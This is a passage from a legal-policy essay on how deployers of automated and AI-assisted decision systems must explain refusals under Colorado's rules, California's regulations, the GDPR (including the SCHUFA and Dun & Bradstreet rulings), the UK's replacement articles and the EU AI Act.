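Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter on hiring, that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026 and that they were not yet final in early December. The biggest addition concerns material influence, which the August text had left undefined. The adopted rules presume that a rank, score, classification or recommendation influenced the decision if the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision.

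The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided, such as evidence that they independently reviewed substantial other information and had enough time, expertise and authority to do so. In the rules' example, the deployer can probably rebut the presumption if a hiring manager studied work samples and interviewed every candidate, even though she saw the AI's scores. It can't if the manager simply hired the top name on the list. According to a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, an earlier option would have applied the presumption only where the output was consistent with the final outcome. Under the adopted text, a decision that went against the output is instead further evidence for the deployer. The US Chamber of Commerce had asked the department to narrow the presumption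 to the statutory standard (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

Other changes are smaller. A deployer now has 15 days to answer a request for more information. The August draft required an immediate answer online and allowed 10 business days by post or email. The definition of financial services now expressly includes loan servicing and debt collection, and the rules set out when a company may decline human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The deadlines for human review are still 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to finish the review, and AI still may not assist the reviewer.

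Nobody is enforcing the law yet. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and Staney reports that a court order bars enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The start date hasn't moved, so a cautious deployer would treat refusals in January as covered. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and deployers get 60 days to cure a violation. The department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust, though Crenshaw objects that such a statement doesn't bind it.

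### A letter to a refused tenant

Suppose a man applies in January 2027 for a Denver apartment that costs $1,800 a month. The landlord's agent reads his application, his bank statements and an email from his former landlord, and scores his risk of missing rent at 71 out of 100. A fixed rule refuses anyone above 65. An employee sees the score and confirms the refusal. The landlord used no credit report, so it owes no federal notice that could take the place of the Colorado one. A letter that followed the August draft might read:

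> We have refused your application to rent Apartment 4B, 210 Alder Street. An automated system read your application, your bank statements and an email from your former landlord, Hillside Rentals. It scored your risk of missing rent at 71 out of 100, and we automatically deny any applicant who scores above 65. An employee saw the score before we refused you but did not read the documents. The principal reasons for your score were two late rent payments in 2026, which Hillside Rentals reported, and the share of your income that the rent would take (44%, based on income of $4,100 a month). From these facts the system inferred that you were likely to miss rent payments. The link below lists the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. You can also ask for your data, correct mistakes in it, and ask for a person to review this decision,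 to the extent commercially reasonable.

A language model could word all of this, but it could supply very little of the content by itself.

| Part of the letter | What a language model could supply | What needs a record of this decision |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal | The wording | The outcome, the apartment and the date |
| The roles of the system and the employee | A description of the usual process | What the employee actually looked at |
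| The score and the cut-off | The wording | The stored score and the rule in force that day |
| The principal reasons and the inference | The wording | The factors that raised this score, and the document each fact came from |
| The link and the rights | All of the text, though a fixed template would do | The system version and data sources shown at the link |

An explanation can easily misstate the employee's role. If the landlord's policy says that staff review every application, a model drafting from the policy will write that somebody reviewed this one, which would be misleading here. The principal reasons are harder to state because, as with a credit refusal, neither the agent's own account nor a log of what it read reliably shows which facts affected the decision. The landlord needs a separate method to identify those facts and has to keep the result.

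Suppose the late payments were really his former flatmate's. He can have the payments corrected but can't demand a different score. If he asked for reconsideration, the August draft required the landlord to make the decision again with the correct data. If the agent's scores vary from run to run, a single new score of 63 wouldn't show whether the correction had caused the change. Even so, the draft didn't require a fixed formula.

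Fixed thresholds also make human review less work. In the draft's example of a store credit card, the reviewer need only check that the system worked and that the applicant's credit score was below the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires a reviewer to consider primary evidence and not default to the system's output. A landlord who relied on the example to avoid opening the flatmate's payment records would be taking a risk.

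### California's narrower test

California's regulations on automated decision-making, made under the state's consumer privacy act, also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they apply only to businesses that the act covers (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Many small landlords will not be covered. For the regulations to apply, the technology must also "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. The technology trade group CCIA points out in its *Comments on Colorado ADMT Rulemaking* (2026) that this is a much higher threshold than Colorado's. During the rulemaking, commenters complained that the proposed definition could cover spreadsheets, calculators and tools that merely assist a person, according to the National Law Review.

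California's test still doesn't exempt fixed rules, because a rule that refuses people automatically replaces human judgement as fully as a learned model does. A business can stay outside the regulations by involving a person who understands the output, considers it alongside other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The employee in the Denver example didn't review the refusal in this way, so the same refusal in California would probably be covered if the landlord were large enough. If she had read the bank statements and made up her own mind, the California regulations wouldn't apply, but in Colorado the landlord would still have to produce evidence of her review.

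The tenant also gets a different explanation in California, and only if he asks for it. He can then learn the logic of the system, how it applied to his data, and how the landlord used the output in deciding about him. A general description of the model wouldn't be enough, but the landlord wouldn't have to rank the principal reasons, which Colorado's August draft would require.

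## Answering a request for an explanation under the GDPR

A refused tenant in California has to ask for an explanation to get one, and people in Europe usually have to ask too. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, also prohibits organisations from automating important decisions unless they have a legal ground for doing so. If they do automate such a decision, they must be able to explain it.

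### When an organisation may automate the whole decision

Article 22 gives people a right not to face a decision based "solely on automated processing", including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict whether they will repay a loan. Recital 71, a passage in the regulation's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision. The EU's highest court reads this right as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

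An organisation may automate the decision only if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In each case, the person must at least be able to put their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Lenders would most like to rely on the contract exception, but they can't easily be sure it applies. The EU's data-protection authorities read it narrowly in guidelines they revised in 2018, under which automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work. They give the example of an employer sifting tens of thousands of job applications as a case that might qualify. A lender with forty applications a week would find the argument much harder to make.

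A stricter limit applies to sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or trade-union membership. An automated decision may rely on such data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. An agent that reads bank statements will come across union subscriptions and payments to clinics. As with dates of birth in US lending, the simplest precaution is to remove those entries before the model reads the file.

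Article 22 doesn't distinguish learned models from fixed rules. A knock-out rule that refuses an application by itself is automated processing, just as a neural network is, so a lender can't escape the article by replacing one with the other. Under Recital 71, organisations should use "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" for profiling, so the legislators evidently expected some of these systems to be statistical models.

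### The dispute over whether a right to explanation exists

Articles 13, 14 and 15 require an organisation that makes automated decisions covered by Article 22 to give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences for them. Articles 13 and 14 apply around the time the organisation obtains the data, which is usually before it decides anything. Article 15 applies when the person asks, which can be after a refusal, and the organisation normally has a month to answer. Recital 71 mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but a recital isn't binding by itself, and Article 22 leaves those words out.

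In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no right to have an individual decision explained, because the legislators had put the explanation in the recital and not among the binding safeguards. They took Article 15 to require only a general account of how the system works, because it repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, which apply before there is a decision to explain. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that Articles 13 to 15 did create a right to explanation, because information is meaningful only if the person can use it, above all to exercise her other rights. In the car-loan case, Wachter and her co-authors' reading would entitle the applicant to learn that the lender compares debts with income, while Selbst and Powles's would entitle her to learn how it used her own debts and income.

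The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in 2025. It first had to decide which company makes the decision when one calculates a score and the other acts on it.

### SCHUFA and the score that is itself a decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores predicting how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly outlined its methods, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts. The data-protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, she appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the case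 to the EU's Court of Justice. The judgment, CJEU (2023), was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out.

The Court held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. As for the effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22.

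The Court argued mainly that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank generally couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. After the ruling, the duties under Article 22 fall on the agency as well as the lender, according to Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether German law authorised the scoring. They seriously doubted that it did, since the relevant provision regulated the use of scores but not their creation.

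The ruling weakens one argument for a deterministic decision layer. Suppose a lender buys a learned score and writes a rule that refuses everyone below 600. The rule is readable and makes the final decision, but it only applies the score, so Article 22 still covers the score. A longer rulebook might change this if its other rules regularly outweighed the score. The Court set no percentage, but a lender can check its own records. If it refused 990 of its last 1,000 applicants with low scores, the score is determining the outcome. If 400 of the 1,000 got loans because they had a guarantor or a long history with the bank, the agency that sold the score has a better argument that it is only one input. Even then, the lender would still be making automated decisions through its rulebook.

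The judgment concerned two companies that each decided for themselves how to use the data, which makes each a "controller" under the GDPR. A software vendor that runs a scoring agent only on a lender's instructions is normally a "processor", and the duty to explain then stays with the lender. On the day of the judgment, the Hamburg data-protection authority compared AI systems that do preparatory work for decisions to credit agencies, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, a legal news item. An agent that writes "recommend refusal" at the top of a memo could be in SCHUFA's position if the staff who read it nearly always agree.

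### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

The case that settled the 2017 dispute began with a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator turned down a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency, which had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in her score, pleaded trade secrecy. In 2019 an Austrian court held that it had explained too little. The agency gave no further explanation, the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went back to court.

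By then the explanation also looked false. The information CK had received showed that she had very good credit standing, but the profiling the operator relied on had rated her unable to afford €10 a month.

The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she was assigned for each factor, and the intervals within which different data are assigned the same value. The expert said the agency should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

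The CJEU took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that Article 15 gives a person a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of the result it reached in her case. Much like Selbst and Powles, the court reasoned that the information exists mainly so that people can express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

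The organisation has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. If the agency had told CK that it weighted her data equally, but the operator had received a result from a different calculation, the agency had to explain how it reached that result. The Court also held that the organisation must give the explanation however complicated the calculation is.

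An organisation also cannot comply by sending the algorithm. The GDPR requires the information to be concise and easy to understand, and the Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. CK could hardly have used the formula on the expert's list, and it would not have been enough by itself under this standard.

The Court also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna judges could find it enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed such counterfactual explanations in 2017, partly because they don't require anyone to explain the model's inner workings. An answer to CK might have told her that she would have passed with the same record at a different address. She could then have challenged the use of her address, which the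 phrase "equal weighting" would have given her no reason to do. The Court permitted this form of explanation but didn't require it, and left the national judges to decide whether it was good enough in CK's case.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion, because someone has to weigh the secret against the person's rights in each case, and the outcome can't be to refuse all information.

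If the organisation believes that an answer would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. This also partly addresses the Vienna court's worry that an organisation could lie. CK might never see other customers' scores, but an authority could examine them to check whether the agency had applied the method it described.

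Fixed rules raise the same problem. A lender may be as keen to hide its cut-offs as an agency is to hide its weights, since applicants who know a cut-off can tailor their applications to it. A lender that uses a large language model often doesn't have the weights, because the model's maker keeps them. But disclosing billions of weights would be an even worse answer than the formula that the Court rejected.

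### Whether learned models and rule engines pass

The judgment doesn't mention fixed rules as a condition of a lawful explanation. The same court did reject self-learning systems in a 2022 ruling, but only under the law on airline passenger data. Under the GDPR, the question is whether a system can supply each element of the explanation.

| What the person must be able to learn | From a learned model | From a rule engine |
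|---|---|---|
| Which of her data the system used | Easy for a scorecard with twelve fields, hard for an agent that read forty pages | Easy for the facts the rules test, though an agent may have extracted those facts |
| The procedure and principles actually applied | Visible in a scorecard; a neural network needs a post-hoc explanation that someone has checked | Visible in the rules, if the rules made the whole decision |
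| Why she got this result | The factors that moved her score | The condition she failed, unless that was a cut-off on a learned score |
| All of this in short, plain wording | Someone has to write it | Someone has to write it |
| What different data would have changed, if the organisation explains it this way | Change the data and run the model again, many times if its output varies | Usually clear from the threshold |

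A learned model can meet every GDPR requirement for an explanation, but explaining an agent that decides from whole documents takes far more work than explaining a points scorecard.

Using a rule engine wouldn't automatically satisfy the GDPR. An engine with 300 rules could print a complete and accurate log of how the applicant fared on each one, but the Court held that a detailed description of every step is insufficient. The lender would still have to pick out the rules that mattered and explain them in ordinary language, and it could leave out an important one or describe it wrongly.

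Determinism still makes an explanation easier to check. The Vienna expert's list of other people's scores would have been useful only because the agency had calculated them all by the same rule. A frozen neural network would have worked as well as handwritten rules for this purpose.

In the car-loan case, a US lender could give only "debt relative to income" as its reason. If the woman applied in Vienna, with the same figures in euros, Article 15 would let her ask for the personal data the lender holds about her as well as the logic of its decision. The Court treated the credit profile that the agency had generated about CK as data CK could see, and the same reasoning should cover an income figure that an agent has calculated. A good answer would tell the woman that the lender put her income at €3,400 and her debt payments at €1,600, that it refuses applicants whose payments exceed 43% of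 income, and that an income of €3,721 would have been enough. She earns €4,200, so she would see that the income figure was wrong and could have it corrected.

### The Hamburg fine and later complaints

Seven months after the judgment, the Hamburg data-protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company €492,000 for explaining too little, as the authority announced in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company had automatically refused credit-card applications from several customers with good credit standing. When they asked why, its answers were too general for them to follow the decisions, according to the authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*.

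The report divides the duty into two stages. When a company collects the data, it must explain in understandable terms what criteria its system uses. If an applicant later asks, it must also explain which factors were decisive in her case. A company that answers every request with the same paragraph from its privacy notice meets only the first requirement. The second requirement is more definite than the Court's "procedure and principles" and comes close to the American rule that lenders must give their principal reasons.

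The company accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated. They worked out wording that let applicants understand a refusal while protecting the company's legitimate secrets. The authority reports that the company now answers customers better, but mentions no order to replace its algorithms with a different kind of system. This counts against the strong claim that only fixed rules can be lawfully explained, although better wording helps only if the company can identify the decisive factors.

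Two weeks after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent the trade association for financial service providers a circular on requests about credit scoring. It has also ruled on a complaint that the campaign group noyb brought for a consumer against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). After SCHUFA, it makes sense to name both companies in such a complaint, since either may turn out to have made the decision.

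Organisations don't have to answer every request. Bion reports in *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request* that the Court has held a request can be abusive if the person makes it only to create grounds for compensation, rather than to check how the organisation uses the data. A customer who has just been refused a credit card and wants to know why is not making that kind of request.

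### When a human is really involved

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation can avoid it by involving a person. Under the 2018 guidelines, that person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result doesn't count.

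The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in April 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had been involved, but the court found that it hadn't shown that their role was much more than symbolic. An organisation therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did. For an underwriter working with an AI agent, useful evidence would include which documents she opened, how long she spent on the file and how often she disagreed with the agent. A court is unlikely to treat the decisions as hers if she approves 200 of the agent's recommendations in an afternoon.

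Under Article 22, passing an agent's output through a deterministic rule engine doesn't count as human involvement. People wrote the rules, but nobody considers the applicant's case when the rules are applied, so the decision is still fully automated.

Real human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, and the right to explanation that the Court recognised applies to decisions within that article. The phrase "at least in those cases" in Articles 13 to 15 leaves room for a wider duty, but neither judgment extended the duty that far. The applicant would keep access to her data but might lose her right to an explanation of the logic. Article 86 of the EU AI Act may then give her a separate right to an explanation, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025).

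### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposed Article 22 would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which organisations may make them. It would also let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision, which would remove the main doubt about that exception. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

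The change then seems to have lost support among governments. The Council, which represents the member states, circulated a first compromise draft in February 2026 (Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026)). According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), that draft appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)). It still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a campaign website. The change could return in those talks, but for now the existing Article 22 is the law. The Commission's amendment mainly concerned when an organisation may automate a decision, so the Court's reading of Article 15 would probably still apply if the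 amendment passed.

### The United Kingdom's replacement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without needing one of the three exceptions, and restrictions like the old ones remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying that test must consider how far profiling produced the decision.

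The safeguards are similar to the EU's. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the information must be. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet ruling into account, but it doesn't bind them.

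## What the EU AI Act adds to the duty to explain

The GDPR right to an explanation does not apply if an underwriter really makes the decision herself. Article 86 of the 2024 EU AI Act covers many of these decisions. It is the last in a chain of duties, because a lender can explain a system only if the company that built it has supplied the means to do so.

### Who owes what to whom

The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those intended for the uses listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education, public benefits and policing. Point 5(b) of the list, quoted in a DLA Piper (2026) briefing for banks, covers evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score.

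The provider must build the system to record events automatically while it runs (Article 12). The provider must also make sure the deployer can interpret the output and use it properly, and must supply instructions that describe any features that help explain the output (Article 13). People must be able to oversee the system, understand its limits and override it (Article 14). These articles don't specify a type of model.

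A deployer must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, a decision about them (Article 26(11)). If the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can also ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

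If an underwriter made the decision in the car-loan case, the lender might explain that its system read the applicant's documents and calculated her debt payments as 47% of her income, and that the underwriter refused the loan because the limit is 43%. The explanation is harder to write if the system produced a risk score of 71 and the underwriter relied on it. The lender could argue that the score and the underwriter's reliance on it are the main elements of the decision, and that Article 86 doesn't mention the logic behind a score.

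BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues more broadly that the explanation must cover the specific data used and how the system reached the outcome. BEUC reads Article 86 in light of its purpose, as the EU's Court of Justice read the GDPR right. Recital 171 of the AI Act supports this reading by describing the explanation as a basis for exercising rights. An applicant who learns only that she scored 71 can't tell whether the system missed her payslips. BEUC therefore seems right that the lender must explain the score, though the Court has yet to interpret Article 86.

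Article 86 entitles the loan applicant to an explanation, but not to a new decision. If the explanation suggests that the lender broke the Act, she can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, but that authority enforces the Act and doesn't reconsider loan decisions.

### How information reaches the applicant

If a software firm builds a credit agent on another company's language model and sells it to a lender, information has to pass through all three companies before it reaches the applicant.

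| From and to | What must pass | Article | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker to software firm | Documentation of the model's capabilities and limits | 53 | August 2025 |
| Model maker to software firm | Information and technical access set out in a written agreement | 25(4) | December 2027 |
| Software firm to lender | A logging function, instructions for use and means of oversight | 12 to 14 | December 2027 |
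| Lender to applicant | Notice that it uses a high-risk system | 26(11) | December 2027 |
| Lender to applicant, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 86 | August 2026, with the doubts described below |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, strengthened the written agreement. Article 25(4) now lists AI models among the things a supplier may provide, and a company that breaches it can be fined. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, except for makers of general-purpose models.

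The chain is weaker if the lender has no software firm and adapts a general-purpose assistant itself. The lender then becomes the provider under Article 25(1), because it has changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one, and must meet Articles 12 to 14. The assistant's maker must supply technical documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the lender with a provider's duties and little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

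Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a maker can't avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if the product's examples or positioning promote them. An assistant advertised with a loan-underwriting demonstration would probably count as high-risk from the start, and its maker would then be the provider. The Commission published this draft for consultation in May 2026, and it was still a draft in August, according to the lawyer Kowalski (2026). Separate guidelines on Article 25 are due to follow.

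Even if the model maker cooperates fully, the lender doesn't get the reasons for a particular refusal. The lender might learn from the documentation that the model sometimes overlooks pages in long scanned files. It would then know to check its agent's work, but it wouldn't know that the agent had missed this applicant's second job. The written agreement also only has to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so the model maker doesn't have to provide a kind of explanation that nobody can yet produce.

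The lender has to find the missing detail in its own records. Article 12 is mainly meant for tracing risks and monitoring the system, and a log could serve those purposes without recording why the agent refused someone. A lender buying an agent should therefore ask for a log that lists every document the agent opened and each figure it extracted, with the page it came from. In the car-loan case, such a log would show that the agent never took a figure from the second set of payslips.

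### Where Article 86 reaches further than the GDPR

Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 applies to any decision taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, including one by an underwriter who reads the agent's memo, looks at the file and decides for herself. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) gives the example of a public body whose algorithm selects people for officials to investigate for fraud. Article 86 could also apply to systems that use no personal data, which the GDPR doesn't cover.

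In other ways Article 86 is narrower. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except safety components in infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply. Annex III includes pricing for life and health insurance but not motor insurance, so a driver whose insurer uses an agent to refuse her cover can't rely on Article 86. A company refused a business loan can't either, because point 5(b) is about the creditworthiness of natural persons.

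Article 6(3) also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment. AlgoSoc warns that operators may classify their own systems as exempt to avoid the duties, and an applicant would then have no right to an explanation under Article 86. This is less likely to happen with credit scoring, because the Act doesn't allow the exemption for a system that profiles people.

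Finally, Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply wherever the GDPR right does. The Court's SCHUFA ruling therefore left less for Article 86 to cover, because it treated a score as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit leaves even less, because it lets consumers ask for an explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involved automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. Article 86 may add little for someone applying for a car loan, but it probably matters more to someone turned down for a job or a benefit by an official who had read a system's recommendation.

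An applicant usually can't know how closely the underwriter followed the system, so she can't tell which right she has. The lender can avoid the problem by writing one answer that satisfies the GDPR and includes what the underwriter did.

### Software that falls outside the Act

These duties apply only if the software is an "AI system". Article 3(1) requires, among other things, that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The lender's 43% ceiling, written as a line of code, is such a rule.

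The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain in more detail which software counts as an AI system, but they aren't binding. They exclude software that follows fixed, human-programmed rules without any "learning, reasoning or modelling", such as a database filter or an ordinary spreadsheet. The Commission approved a first version in February 2025 and adopted the text that July.

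The word "reasoning" makes the boundary less clear, because Recital 12 counts some logic-based software as AI. The guidelines give the example of an early expert system for medical diagnosis, in which programmers encoded doctors' knowledge and the software drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms. Handwritten rules can therefore fall within the Act if an engine combines them to reach conclusions. Yet the guidelines later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. The 2026 regulation's new list of AI types includes symbolic AI and expert systems, which suggests a wider definition of AI. A simple knock-out rule is outside the Act, but a credit rulebook with 300 rules that feed into one another could be inside or outside it.

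A lender should assume that the Act covers its learned scorecard, even if the scorecard uses logistic regression, as many do. The guidelines exclude some systems connected with statistical methods such as linear or logistic regression, on the ground that they don't go beyond basic data processing. But that exclusion is for systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, which scorecards don't do. The guidelines also exclude very simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's. A scorecard that weighs twelve facts about an applicant goes well beyond that, and Annex III lists credit scoring by name.

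### What a lender gains from fixed rules

The definition encourages rule-based design, because a lender that uses only simple fixed rules does not have to keep logs, give notice or explain decisions under the Act's high-risk provisions. But the exclusion depends on how the software works and who defined its rules, and has little to do with whether anyone can understand it. For example, the Act probably covers a readable points scorecard but may well exempt a complicated set of if-then statements that no current employee fully understands.

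Colorado's statute avoids this difference by covering both. In Europe, an applicant refused by fixed rules alone can still ask for an explanation under the GDPR. But if a person makes the decision after reading a rule engine's recommendation, the applicant may have no such right under either the GDPR or the AI Act.

Rule-based systems that do count as high-risk AI have a second, smaller advantage. Under the amended Article 10, a system with no trained model must meet the data-quality requirements only for its testing data.

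Adding a rule layer around a learned model helps much less. If the rule is a cut-off on a learned score, the decision still depends on the model's output. According to the law firm William Fry, the draft classification guidelines treat a system that evaluates creditworthiness as high-risk whatever other functions it has. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, explains that human involvement doesn't change the classification either, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. The same reasoning should apply to a rule layer. The layer may make the system easier to interpret and oversee, which would help with Articles 13 and 14, but the duties remain.

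A system is most likely to escape Article 86 if a language model only extracts figures and fixed rules make the whole decision. The provider could argue that the model only prepares for the assessment and that the rules aren't AI. If that argument succeeded, the car-loan applicant would have no Article 86 right to learn about the document reading, where the error occurred. She would still have her GDPR right, because no person made the decision.

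The argument is weaker if a vendor sells the reader and the rules together as a credit-decision product. The draft guidelines define a system's purpose by its instructions, contracts and sales materials, and that product's purpose would be to evaluate creditworthiness.

### When the duties apply

The 2026 regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. For Annex III uses, it postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These sections contain the classification rules, Articles 12 to 14, and the duties in Articles 25 and 26. The right to an explanation, Article 86, is in Chapter IX, which the regulation didn't postpone, so it still applies from 2 August 2026, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. The right therefore started sixteen months before the duties that are supposed to provide the content of the explanations.

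Article 86 may be hard to use in the meantime. It covers "high-risk" systems, but Article 6, which makes the Annex III systems high-risk, has been postponed. Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system is on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this means a lender using a credit system already on the market today owes no explanation under Article 86.

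The literal reading of the postponement is probably the stronger one, because a preamble can't override an article. The argument for a less strict reading is that the regulation's preamble justifies the postponement by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, and a lender can explain a refusal to an applicant without either. Even if the duty is postponed, a lender that answers requests for an explanation takes on little extra work, because it needs much the same information for its GDPR replies.

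The exemption could last a long time because it applies to a system's type and model. A lender could buy a credit product in 2029 and still be exempt if the vendor first sold it in 2027 and hasn't significantly changed its design. An agent is likely to lose the exemption sooner than a scorecard, since its vendor may replace the underlying language model every few months, and a new model or a new rule layer could well count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

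Harmonised standards, the technical standards that let a provider presume it complies with the Act, were still late when the regulation appeared, so providers had no guidance from them on which type of model to use. The standards are voluntary, so even a future one that favoured readable models wouldn't make such models compulsory. The regulation sorts AI systems by technology, with separate codes for expert systems, machine learning and generative AI, and it places agentic AI under "emerging" technologies. But the codes only record which systems an outside assessment body is competent to check, and among the Annex III uses they currently matter only for biometrics.

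## Giving reasons as a public authority

A benefits office that uses an AI agent may, like a lender, owe explanations under the GDPR and the AI Act. It also owes reasons under public law, which courts developed for human officials. A bank can refuse a loan for almost any lawful commercial reason, and the applicant can try another bank. A public authority has only the powers the law gives it, and a man who loses his disability benefit can't get it from a competitor. Reasons help him decide whether to appeal, and they let a court check that the authority used its power for a purpose the law allows.

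### The grounds on which an agency acted

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires federal agencies to state their grounds briefly when they deny a written application. It also requires courts to set aside agency action that is arbitrary or capricious. The Act contains little detail on what makes reasons good enough, so judges have supplied most of it.

The central rule, which is older than the Act, is that an agency's order is valid only if the grounds the agency actually relied on can support it. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in 1943 in *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had refused to let a company's managers convert shares they bought during its reorganisation. The SEC relied on principles that judges had developed about managers' duties, and the Court found that those principles didn't support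 the refusal. The SEC might have justified the refusal in another way, but the Court considered only the grounds it had relied on. Frankfurter (1943), the justice who wrote the opinion, added that the Court wasn't asking for reasons in any particular form or with "artistic refinement".

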